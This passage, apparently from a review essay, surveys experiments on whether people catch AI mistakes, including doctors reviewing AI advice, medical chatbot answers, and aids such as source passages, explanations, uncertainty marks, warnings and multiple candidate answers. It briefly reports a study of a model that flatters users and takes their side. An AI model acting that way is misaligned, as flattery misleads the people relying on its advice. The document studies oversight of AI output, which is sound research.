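In the first block, the AI was working well, and accepting every recommendation would have left 10 errors in 100. When the doctors made the final decision, there were about 19. Their review added more errors than it removed, as in the worked example.

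Only 12.5 percent of participants mentioned the decline without prompting, and 37.5 percent did so when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Average trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, although by then every recommendation was wrong.

Schlicker and colleagues also tested a popular remedy, asking people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar for AI agents. The hope is that people who have already examined the evidence will treat the AI's answer as a second opinion. Half of the participants, chosen at random, judged each recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. The other half saw the recommendation before they heard the recording.

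Judging before seeing the AI's answer showed no sign of the benefit the researchers had predicted. In the last block, people who judged first scored 52 percent and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65 percent. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm.

The doctors' first, unaided answers help to explain why. The accuracy of those answers held steady through all four blocks, but the doctors' confidence in them fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Someone who keeps disagreeing with a system that is supposedly 96 percent accurate can reasonably conclude that the mistakes are her own. Some participants then changed right answers to wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively. If it is correct, judging first might work better when users are also told accurately how reliable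 the system currently is, which these participants never were.

The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last one, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI's errors in that block from the effect of the strange display. Its results also may not apply to generated text. Unlike a one-word label, a written answer contains claims that a doctor can look up. But fluent prose could also be more persuasive than a label. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

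The same review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience made more difference. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the least experienced readers' accuracy from 79.7 to 19.8 percent and the most experienced readers' accuracy from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. Experience had no detectable effect among Schlicker and colleagues' participants. This may be partly because only about a tenth of those participants, who assessed heart sounds, were cardiologists, while the radiologists were working in their own specialty.

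### Experts and lay readers on the same answers

Expertise presumably matters even more for finding mistakes in text than in code, because a programmer can run code to see whether it works, while a reader has to know the facts or look them up.

In *MedHalu*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared medical experts with lay people on the same 500 answers to health questions. They divided the answers into ten batches and had three experts and three lay people judge each batch. All the judges were native English speakers in Britain. The experts had at least an undergraduate degree in health or medicine, and the lay people had no medical background. One false answer in the benchmark states that pneumonia is mainly caused by long exposure to cold, and that dairy products can contribute. A reader who grew up hearing that people catch chills from being cold might find the first half convincing.

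The experts scored 0.70 and the lay people 0.57 on macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers. The experts' lead varied with the type of question. When the questions came from articles on a health website, experts judged 81 percent of answers correctly and lay people 67 percent. For questions about medicines, the figures were 73 and 58 percent. For the longer, messier questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine, they were 59 and 51 percent.

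This is good evidence that medical training helps, but it doesn't reliably show how often people would catch a chatbot's real mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues produced the false answers by instructing GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to write something plausible but incorrect. About three-quarters of the answers in their benchmark are wrong. If the sample had the same mix, calling every answer wrong would have been more accurate than the experts' judgments on two of the three sets of questions. The paper also reports almost perfect agreement between its experts and the intended labels in a validation step, which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 59 to 81 percent.

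Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, used answers closer to those that people actually receive. They collected chatbot responses about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, in which errors were often buried in otherwise correct text. Twenty readers went through them section by section and flagged anything they thought was inaccurate. GPT-5 then searched for errors that the readers had missed. Doctors and, separately, online workers who had passed a fact-checking test ruled on the disputed sections.

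A single reader found only about 21 percent of the errors that the doctors confirmed. The readers seldom raised false alarms, and the doctors upheld 87 percent of their objections. Spotting some of the errors didn't require medical knowledge. The instructions to readers included an answer about killing a parasite in pork by freezing, which called for 6 days at 20°F, 12 days at 10°F and 20 days at 5°F. Colder meat should need less time, so a reader who compares the numbers can see that something is wrong without knowing the correct ones.

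Measured against the doctors' rulings, medical professionals surprisingly found 12 percent of the errors, compared with 22 percent for students training for medical professions and 37 percent for AI researchers.

Each group had only six to eight people and read a different selection of answers, and Cecil and Freedman didn't design the study to compare them, so the results don't establish that doctors are worse than computer scientists at judging medical advice. The AI researchers and students also had to find at least one source for every answer, while the medical professionals could rely on what they knew. Cecil and Freedman suggest that this difference may explain the gap. That would fit with *MedHalu*, where the experts who did well reported combining their own knowledge with reference sites such as that of the National Health Service. A fair test would give doctors and lay people the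 same answers and vary who has to look things up.

The 21 percent may be somewhat too low. The readers were told not to verify references, but some of the errors that the doctors and fact-checkers confirmed were bad citations. The doctors and fact-checkers also saw the comments of the readers and of GPT-5, which could have swayed them. Pairs of doctors agreed on 81 percent of the sections they both judged, and pairs of fact-checkers on 67 percent. Still, some of the missed errors were serious. The doctors called the problem major in 35 percent of their initial judgements, which they made before reading any comments.

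Cecil and Freedman also asked their readers to rate each response as a whole. Most of the longer responses with the highest possible rating contained at least one wrong section. Most patients don't read a chatbot's answer section by section, so someone who reads it once and finds it generally sound may be right and still come away with the wrong dose.

General expertise is sometimes little help in spotting an error that sounds as plausible as the truth. In *MedFabric*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) took correct medical answers and had a model introduce one small factual error into each, for example by changing the risk of death for patients "with" head injuries to the risk for those "without". Three people with biomedical training judged a sample of 120 pairs with the help of a retrieved passage. They scored 53.3 percent on macro-F1, where guessing would give about 50. Kwok and colleagues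 had kept only errors that had already fooled a language model, so these cases were deliberately hard.

### How the laboratory differs from the office

To measure how often people notice mistakes, someone other than the participant has to establish which outputs are wrong. Most of these researchers knew this in advance, while Cecil and Freedman had doctors and fact-checkers judge the disputed sections afterwards. In both cases, the participant's situation differs from that of someone doing ordinary work.

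Mistakes are far more common in the laboratory than in ordinary use. The coding agent's first attempt was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks, and half of the assertions were wrong. People would stop using a tool that failed that often. People tend to miss rare targets in visual searches, so they may well catch a smaller share of a good model's occasional mistakes. Participants also know they are in a study, and may look harder than they would at work.

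However, low stakes can make people check less in an experiment than they would in real work. One of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* admitted putting in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes", and said they would check more on a serious task. In interviews before the experiment, other regular users of AI told the researchers much the same, but added that they check less when they are in a hurry. Important work is often urgent too, so it isn't clear whether people would check it more or less.

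People also know more about their own work than about a task set in an experiment. The participants learned about the gym from a brief, and the doctors heard a heartbeat without seeing the patient. The salon owner knows her prices and her regulars, and that nobody can colour hair in half an hour. But she has no brief that lists what a booking app must do, so she could miss a requirement that a brief would have stated.

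Finally, an experiment ends when the participant hands in the work, so any defect the participant overlooked counts as missed. In a real gym, the member who never got her £40 back would probably complain, and somebody would then find the billing defect, refund her and perhaps search through every other member's account.

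## Laboratory experiments: explanations, sources and other aids to checking

People often miss half or more of a model's mistakes when they look for them without help, so designers have tried to make the mistakes easier to find. Suppose the salon owner gives a model her forty-page lease and asks how much notice she must give before moving out. The model answers three months, but the lease requires six.

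The product could show her the clause about notice beside the answer. With this *source passage*, she can compare two numbers instead of searching forty pages. The product could also show an *explanation*, a model's reasons for the answer, in the hope that she will spot a bad step. It could colour the words "three months" as an *uncertainty mark*, so that she knows which words are doubtful and where to look. Or it could print a *general warning* that the model makes mistakes, to prompt her to check at all.

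### Whole articles, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared source passages and explanations with the plain document. They recruited 162 Americans online and asked each to judge 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30 percent of the answers were plausible false versions that the researchers had asked a model to write. One article reported that feeding predators elsewhere had cut their raids on the nests of a Scottish grouse from 53 to 22 percent. The false version said that breeding success had risen by 35 percent and sightings of predators had fallen by 70 percent.

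One group of 54 could open the whole article. A second group saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked closest to the answer's wording, and the third read a model's explanation.

| | Whole article | Passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
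| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers detected | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows follow from the others. Accuracy counts the right answers people accepted and the wrong ones they rejected, while acceptance counts everything they accepted. With 30 percent of the answers wrong, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.3 × (2d − 1), where d is the detection rate.

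Both aids saved time, and neither significantly changed overall accuracy or confidence. But people who read explanations caught only about four in ten wrong answers, while the other groups caught seven or eight. This doesn't show up in overall accuracy because the explanations also stopped people from rejecting right answers. They seem to have made people more willing to accept any answer.

The explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that produced the answers. Trust was 5.4 on a seven-point scale among people shown explanations, compared with 4.1 among those shown the whole article and 4.3 among those shown passages. But people trusted the explanations themselves no more than the other groups trusted the passages or the article.

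The aid's effect on accuracy also depended on the type of answer. For short answers, such as a location, it made no clear difference. For lists and summaries, people did better with the whole article than with explanations, and possibly better than with passages, which can leave out something the reader needs.

The instructions given to the AI that wrote the explanations probably made them more harmful. Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI will check the answer", but they had instructed that AI to "justify why this answer is appropriate". Although it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong, participants were mostly reading a defence of the answer that they believed was a check. A model asked to look for mistakes might have helped them more. Participants also couldn't open the article to verify the explanation, whereas users of many products can.

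### What an aid has to improve

An aid to checking should increase the share of wrong outputs that people catch. Speed, confidence and average accuracy can all improve while people catch fewer mistakes.

Average accuracy is especially misleading when the model is mostly right. Suppose 5 in 100 answers were wrong and the rates in the table stayed the same. People with explanations would judge about 95 percent of the answers correctly, and people with the whole article about 90 percent. The explanations would look like the better aid, even though people using them would miss three of the five mistakes and people with the article would miss about one.

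The false alarm rate also has to stay low. By this standard, the passages did fairly well. They cut the time by more than a quarter without any sign of lower detection, but people who read them rejected more right answers. A false alarm may only require a second look, though, while a wrong answer that someone accepts goes into the dataset.

### Why a passage is better evidence than an explanation

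Evidence helps a person judge an answer only when it would look different if the answer were wrong. Suppose a user asks a model for the notice period in a lease, which is six months. The clause in the lease is the same whatever the model answers, so a wrong answer will conflict with it. But the model writes its explanation to fit its answer. If it confuses the notice period with the deposit and answers three months, it can explain that answer just as fluently.

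Irons and colleagues, drawing on research on automation, point out that a passage saves the user the work of gathering information but leaves the decision to her. Their explanations also recommended a decision, and people who receive a recommendation tend to become less engaged and worse at catching errors.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people judged whether claims were true. With no help, they were right 59 percent of the time. Passages from Wikipedia raised this to 73 percent and ChatGPT's explanations to 74 percent. People took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanations, compared with 2.53 with the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, its readers were right only 35 percent of the time, which was worse than people did on the same claims with passages (54 percent) or with no help (49 percent).

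To make people rely less on wrong explanations, Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both that a claim was true and that it was false. One claim was that a single spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. This is true, but the model also had to argue that it was false, and it wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted the claim. People who saw both arguments did rely less on wrong explanations, but they did no better overall than people who read the passages. Adding explanations to the passages didn't help either.

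In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) varied the two aids independently in a larger experiment. Each of 308 people answered eight hard questions, each with two possible answers, while seeing a model's answer. Half of the model's answers were wrong. The model's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
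|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Right answers rejected | 32.8% | 21.8% | 26.6% | 20.1% |

Sources alone improved both rates. Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and incorrect, and adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the gain in detection. All the detection rates are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong.

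People opened a source link on only about a quarter of the occasions when they had one, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. Those who did open a link rejected 37 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but ignored them. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a passage displayed beside the answer has an obvious advantage over a link, because people don't have to click to see it.

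Explanations did help when they contradicted themselves. One answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People rejected 30 percent of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction and 17 percent of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and a better model would presumably contradict itself less often.

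Source passages also have limits. The salon owner can't tell from the notice clause that another clause, twenty pages later, lets her leave early. She also has to understand what she is shown, and for her booking app the equivalent of a source passage is the code, which she can't read.

### Marks on doubtful parts

Early designs for uncertainty marks flagged words to which the model had assigned a low probability, on the assumption that an improbable word is a doubtful one. But a model naming a function in a program can choose among many good names, so each is improbable even though none is wrong.

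Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, give an example in which marks of this kind fell on a function's name, but the mistake was a 1 that should have been −1. They had 30 programmers correct three short programs, one without marks, one with marks based on probability, and one with marks on the places that other programmers had edited when correcting the same code. The probability marks brought no benefit. Under a ten-minute limit, people worked about a minute faster with the edit-based marks than with the probability marks, and made more targeted changes. Their programs passed 50 percent of the tests, compared with 38 percent without marks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The edit-based marks also depended on programmers who had already corrected the code, which a real product wouldn't have.

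Marking which figures are doubtful can help people catch a model's mistakes when the marks fall in the right places. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. In the last comparison, the model tended to get one car's cargo space wrong. Without marks, 26 percent of people chose the right car, compared with 53 percent when doubtful figures appeared in red and 58 percent when reliable figures also appeared in green. The conditions were favourable because the researchers had arranged for the mistakes to come with low confidence and for a second query to return the right figures.

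Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested more realistic marks with 192 people without medical jobs, who answered eight hard medical questions with a model's help. The model was wrong on four. Some people saw no marks, while others saw uncertainty scores for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. The scores came from the model, and the researchers deliberately kept them even where the model was confident and wrong.

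None of the marks improved accuracy. People rejected about 48 percent of the wrong answers without marks and between 43 and 48 percent with them. Marks on words made people agree with the model more often overall. Marks on reasoning steps made people check less elsewhere, and the share of answers for which they opened a link fell from 56 to 32 percent. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display of reasoning steps may have seemed informative enough that people saw no need to check elsewhere.

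Marking suspect sentences worked better in a small experiment by Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*. Twelve people answered quiz questions about fictional company documents, using a model's summary that often contained mistakes the researchers had inserted. They could also open the documents. Their accuracy was 78.1 percent without marks, 84.4 percent when suspect sentences were in one colour, and 87.5 percent when different colours separated sentences that contradicted the documents from those the documents didn't support. Adding written explanations left accuracy at 86.9 percent, but people tended to rank that version as the most useful, so a product team that relied on users' preferences would probably have chosen it.

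The quality of the marks probably accounts for much of the difference between these results. Kamei and colleagues used GPT-5 to mark suspect sentences. It flagged all 104 sentences that contradicted the documents or lacked support in them, and only 19 of the 501 sound ones. When they deliberately mislabeled half of another set of summaries, people scored 79 percent on those and 90 percent on the rest. The two halves contained different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

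If a detector is that good, the product should probably correct sentences that contradict a document instead of marking them for the user. Marks make more sense when the system can detect that a claim lacks support but the user is better able to find out whether it is true.

Marks also affect how people read the unmarked text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring uncertainty in parts of an answer, warns that users may reasonably assume unmarked text has been checked. The risk is greatest when the scores are based on how consistently a model answers the same question, because a mistake it makes every time gets the lowest uncertainty score. A salon owner who sees one red phrase in a summary of her lease might check only that phrase and trust an unmarked mistake two lines below.

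### General warnings

A general warning looks the same on right and wrong answers, so people can't use it to tell which ones to reject. It can only make them warier of every answer or get them to check more carefully.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found some evidence of more careful checking. They asked about 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. People first answered alone, then saw a model's advice and could change their answers. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem".

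On the logic questions, people whose first answer differed from the model's resisted 44 percent of its bad advice without the reminder and 56 percent with it. They took 66 percent of the good advice without the reminder and 71 percent with it. Neither change was clearly significant by itself, but together they significantly improved how well people distinguished good advice from bad. Marks on improbable words seemed instead to make people more distrustful of the advice in general. People who saw those marks resisted 62 percent of the bad advice but took only 52 percent of the good. With the jars, neither aid significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

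So a one-sentence reminder can help, at least on some tasks and for people who have just tried the question themselves. But Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to ignore it. Each participant saw the reminder four times, whereas a regular chatbot user might see one thousands of times. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers in medicine, finance and AI, also points to the problem of attaching the same wording to many kinds of answer.

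A more specific warning may change what people think of a model without changing what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a model that tended to flatter them and take their side. A banner disclosing only that they were talking to an AI had no measurable effect on their opinion of it. Banners that described the flattery made people rate the model as less objective, but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed them. The experiment concerned advice with no single right answer, so it doesn't directly measure how well people detect errors, but it does show that a drop in trust isn't proof that a warning works.

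### Can people spend the saved time on harder cases?

Defenders of quick aids such as explanations can reply that these experiments measure performance on each answer separately, while real users have many answers to check. If explanations help a user check the easy answers quickly, she can spend the time she saves on the hard ones and catch more mistakes overall.

The figures from Irons and colleagues give an idea of what this would take. Suppose a reader has 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong. Checking them all against the whole article takes about 76 minutes and catches 22 of the mistakes. Checking with explanations takes about 42 minutes and catches 12. In the 34 minutes she saves, she could recheck about 45 of the 87 answers she accepted, this time against the article. If she chooses them at random, they will contain about 9 of the 18 mistakes she missed, and she will catch about 7.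 That brings her total to 19, fewer than the 22 she would have caught by using the article throughout.

To benefit overall, the user has to choose what to recheck better than chance. She may be able to, because participants were less confident about lists and summaries, where the explanations did the most harm. She could accept the locations and recheck the summaries.

In Si and colleagues' experiment, people spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they weren't putting more effort into the claims that needed it. Sources had a better effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment. When shown without explanations, they added about 30 seconds to the time people spent on wrong answers and 11 seconds to the time they spent on right ones.

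The car experiment provides the most encouraging evidence. Among people who had asked for the whole comparison in a single query, Spatharioti and colleagues counted how many then asked a useful follow-up question. Without marks, 2 of 19 did so, whether the model's answer was right or wrong. With marks, 5 of 24 did so when the answer was right and 15 of 31 when it was wrong. The marks therefore directed extra effort towards the mistakes, but people spent additional time on this rather than time saved on easier comparisons.

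None of these experiments tests the defenders' claim directly. That would require giving two groups an hour each with the same mixed set of answers, letting them divide the time as they liked, and counting the remaining mistakes.

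## Experiments with several candidate answers

A product can show the user several answers instead of helping her check one. Suppose the salon owner asks a model three times how much notice her lease requires, and it answers "three months", "six months" and "six months". She knows that at least one answer is wrong, which she couldn't have learned from a single fluent reply. The right answer may well be among the three, but she still has to pick it out.

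### How well the user has to choose

Suppose each of three candidates is right with probability 0.7, and their mistakes are independent. All three are wrong 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent of the time, so at least one is right 97.3 percent of the time. That is the highest score a user can get by choosing among the three, and reaching it requires picking a right candidate whenever there is one.

Her choice matters only in the *mixed cases*, where some candidates are right and others wrong.

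| Right candidates | Share of questions | Share answered correctly by picking at random |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| Two | 44.1% | 29.4% |
| One | 18.9% | 6.3% |
| None | 2.7% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 70.0% |

The mixed cases make up 63 percent of questions. If she chooses correctly in a share q of them, her overall accuracy is 0.343 + 0.63q. To beat the 0.7 she would get from a single answer, q has to exceed (0.7 − 0.343)/0.63, or about 57 percent.

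Picking at random achieves that, because a random pick from equally good candidates is equivalent to taking the model's first answer. So a user who can't tell the candidates apart reads more without becoming more accurate, and one who finds the wrong answers more convincing does worse. To reach 90 percent accuracy, a user would have to choose correctly in 88 percent of the mixed cases.

The salon owner can do fairly well without knowing the subject by following the majority. Two or more of the three candidates are right on 78.4 percent of questions, so she has some reason to believe the two answers that say six months. But this depends on the candidates making their mistakes independently.

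### Candidates that share mistakes

Answers from the same model often aren't independent. If a lease's notice clause is oddly worded, a model that misreads it once will probably misread it again.

Suppose a misconception makes all three candidates wrong on 15 of every 100 questions, their mistakes on the other 85 are independent, and each candidate is still right 70 percent of the time overall. At least one candidate is then right on 84.5 percent of questions, down from 97.3 percent when all mistakes are independent. The share of questions with both right and wrong candidates falls from 63 percent to 37, and the user has to choose correctly on about 61 percent of those to do better than a single candidate.

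The shared misconception also makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. If a question has two possible answers, three candidates that agree are right 93 percent of the time when they are independent, but only 75 percent of the time with the shared misconception, which is barely better than a single answer.

The user could also open the lease whenever the candidates disagree, instead of trying to choose between them. The first answer is wrong on 30 of every 100 questions. The candidates disagree on about 27 of those 30 when mistakes are independent, but on only about half of them with the misconception.

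For two candidates, a formula given by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows how much sharing matters. If the candidates are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two candidate answers are each wrong 30 percent of the time, both are wrong on 9 percent of questions when the correlation ρ between their errors is 0, on 19.5 percent when it is 0.5, and on 30 percent when it is 1, because the second candidate is then wrong whenever the first is.

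With three or more candidates, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, more than twice the 2.3 percent that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Chen points out that no method that must output one of the candidates can be right on those problems. A person can reject all the candidates and work out the answer herself.

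Getting candidates from different companies' models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes. A model from Google and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed.

A correct answer among the candidates can also be hard to pick out. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions, and at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions. But a majority vote scored only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so the vote often went to a wrong answer. Some of the 98.4 percent may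 also be luck, because with 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question, a weak model will sometimes guess right.

### What people do with several answers

For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use GitHub's Copilot, then a new assistant, which could open a pane with up to ten suggestions for the same piece of code. Many liked the pane when they didn't know how to proceed. Some copied just one useful line or combined parts of different suggestions, which is another way to do better than any single candidate.

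Programmers also took repetition as a sign that Copilot was confident. One, who had never used a particular networking library, saw that several suggestions called the same method and accepted the first. This was reasonable, since a method that keeps appearing is probably one that many programmers use. But repetition does little to rule out a common misconception. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples for each case. A model could give the same answer repeatedly because of a bias, a memorised shortcut or a tendency to choose options by their position in the list, so Ding concludes that consistency alone isn't a reliable measure of confidence.

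Five of the programmers disliked the separate pane, and one of them spent a long time trying to work out how the suggestions differed and asked for the differences to be highlighted. Others assumed the suggestions were ranked, so they studied the first closely and skimmed the rest. Barke and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one sees first. They described how programmers work but didn't measure how often each habit led to a wrong choice.

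In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of conflicting answers. They asked 252 people which European country had the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany. Passages that gave the same answer were paraphrases of each other, much as a model might repeat a mistake in new words.

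When all the passages agreed, 54 of the 57 people who had started with a different answer switched to the assistant's. When three passages split two to one, about 70 percent of those who had disagreed with the majority switched to it. They followed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong:

| Three passages, split two to one | Switched to the majority's answer |
|---|---|
| Person began wrong, majority right | 27 of 38 (71%) |
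| Person began right, majority wrong | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement therefore made people less willing to follow the assistant, but it didn't help them recognise when they should follow it. The second group is small, and everyone answered the same question.

Lee and colleagues also asked participants about details in the passages. After adjusting for how many passages were right and which came first, they found that people understood more when two passages conflicted. One participant reported having to stop and consider each passage because of the differences. Conflict among three passages had no significant effect, perhaps because people skimmed the extra text or went with the majority answer.

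The researchers recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than about 90 percent of the time and two when it is less accurate. But I doubt that conflict between the two passages explains the whole benefit of showing both, because in their simulation the benefit grew as the simulated model approached perfect accuracy, where the passages would hardly ever conflict. Part of the benefit may have come from reading the same facts twice.

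Later experiments added explanations to the candidate answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the 37.7 percent the model achieved alone.

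Most of the gain came from people adopting the model's correct answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's own answer was right and by 5.3 where it was wrong, though the smaller rise wasn't statistically significant. People also anchored on the first answer and discounted the second, even when the second was right. Shuffling the order of the candidates was an obvious remedy.

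### Three shuffled candidates, or a question in pieces

Several of the same researchers tried this on a much larger scale in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. The questions came from eight datasets, on topics including obscure facts, cultural knowledge, people's preferences between two chatbot replies, and fairness. For each question, three people answered alone, three with one kind of help and three with another. The researchers took the most common answer in each group of three, so the results below describe groups rather than individuals.

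One kind of help was a list of up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a short reason for each. To reduce anchoring, Shi and colleagues put the candidates in random order and hid the model's confidence in them. Raters then gave their own final answer.

For the other kind, Google's Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into smaller ones. It filled in the answers that had high confidence, measured by how often its repeated attempts agreed, and left the rest blank. Raters could edit these answers and fill in the blanks. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

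| | Three candidates (Sonnet) | Pre-filled subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| People alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| People's accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% alone, 20.6% with help | 36.2% alone, 21.8% with help |
| People's accuracy where the model was right | about 76% alone, 84% with help | about 78% alone, 89% with help |

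Seeing Sonnet's candidate answers barely changed the committees' overall accuracy, but it made them much worse on the questions Sonnet got wrong. Out of every 100 questions, committees working alone correctly answered about 13 that Sonnet missed, compared with about 7 when they had Sonnet's candidates. They made up for most of this loss by correctly answering about 5 more of the questions that Sonnet also got right, but a product could have gotten those 5 right by using Sonnet's answers without a committee.

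We can put these figures into the error formula by treating people's accuracy on questions the model got wrong as the share of its mistakes that they notice and repair. Giving people three candidates would then reduce errors only if the model were wrong on more than about 44 percent of questions. For the subtasks, the threshold is about 33 percent. Sonnet was wrong on 35 percent and Gemini on 37 percent, which is why people did worse than the model with three candidates but slightly better with the subtasks.

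### Why raters missed the right candidate

Sometimes Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right. Among raters who chose a listed candidate in these cases, only 11 percent chose the right one in a dataset about whether an AI's message was deceptive, and 16 percent in the dataset about preferences between replies. Both datasets had two possible answers, so choosing at random would have been right about half the time.

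This doesn't mean that raters chose worse than chance across all the mixed cases, since Sonnet's favourite was right in many others. Some of these questions, which had misled a capable model, would also have misled people anyway. But raters couldn't see which candidate Sonnet preferred, and that candidate's place in the list was random, so the order can't explain why they kept choosing it. The reasons Sonnet wrote may have revealed its preference.

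In one example, a user asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones. Two replies made the same four points. One ended by asking whether these points resembled what the user had seen in a movie, while the other had a generic introduction and conclusion. The user preferred the reply that mentioned the movie, and all three unaided raters agreed.

Sonnet favoured the generic reply. Its stated reasons were that the reply had a good introduction and conclusion, and that the question about a movie seemed out of place. All three raters who saw these reasons chose the generic reply. So did all three who saw Gemini's subtasks, one of which was to check whether the user had mentioned a movie, with the answer "no" already filled in. However, nobody saw the earlier conversation, in which the movie may have come up, so the raters were following a sensible argument based on incomplete evidence.

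People often had little to add when a question was broken into subtasks, even though having to supply what the model doesn't know should keep them thinking. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the subtasks, and 86.5 percent of sessions had no blanks.

Subtasks could also lead people away from the model's correct answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born a given number of years after two other Danes. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but the three raters saw only its subtasks. Each started from a different pre-filled fact and arrived at a different wrong director. One had seen Refn's name as a low-confidence suggestion in the first round and dropped it in the second.

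### Where help raised accuracy, and how far to trust the comparison

Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on the bias task, which used legislation and medical sources for questions about when groups of people should be treated differently. On the 58 questions held back for testing, committees of people who knew little about the subject scored 37.9 percent without help, 69.0 percent with three candidate answers and 72.4 percent with subtasks. But Sonnet scored 84.5 percent by itself and Gemini 72.4 percent, so the committees' judgement added nothing to the models' accuracy.

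On the obscure facts, by contrast, showing three candidates lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. Sonnet couldn't search the web when it produced the candidates, although it could when the researchers measured its accuracy on its own. The instructions were unclear about whether raters could search, and nobody knows how many did. People working alone scored about 80 percent on these questions, so I suspect that many looked up the answers, and that seeing a list of plausible candidates led others not to.

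Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons are observational. They collected the three sets of answers in separate studies in July and August 2026, and they can't confirm from their records that people were assigned at random. Only 13 people supplied the unaided answers for the bias task, so some of the gain there could reflect who those people were. They also tested each kind of help with only one model, so they can't tell whether a difference between the two kinds comes from the method or the model.

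Still, differences between the groups of raters can't easily explain the main result. A less able group would do worse on all kinds of question, whereas people with help did worse where the model was wrong and better where it was right. The same pattern appeared with both kinds of help. Explanations had a similar effect on people checking a single answer, who accepted more right answers and more wrong ones.

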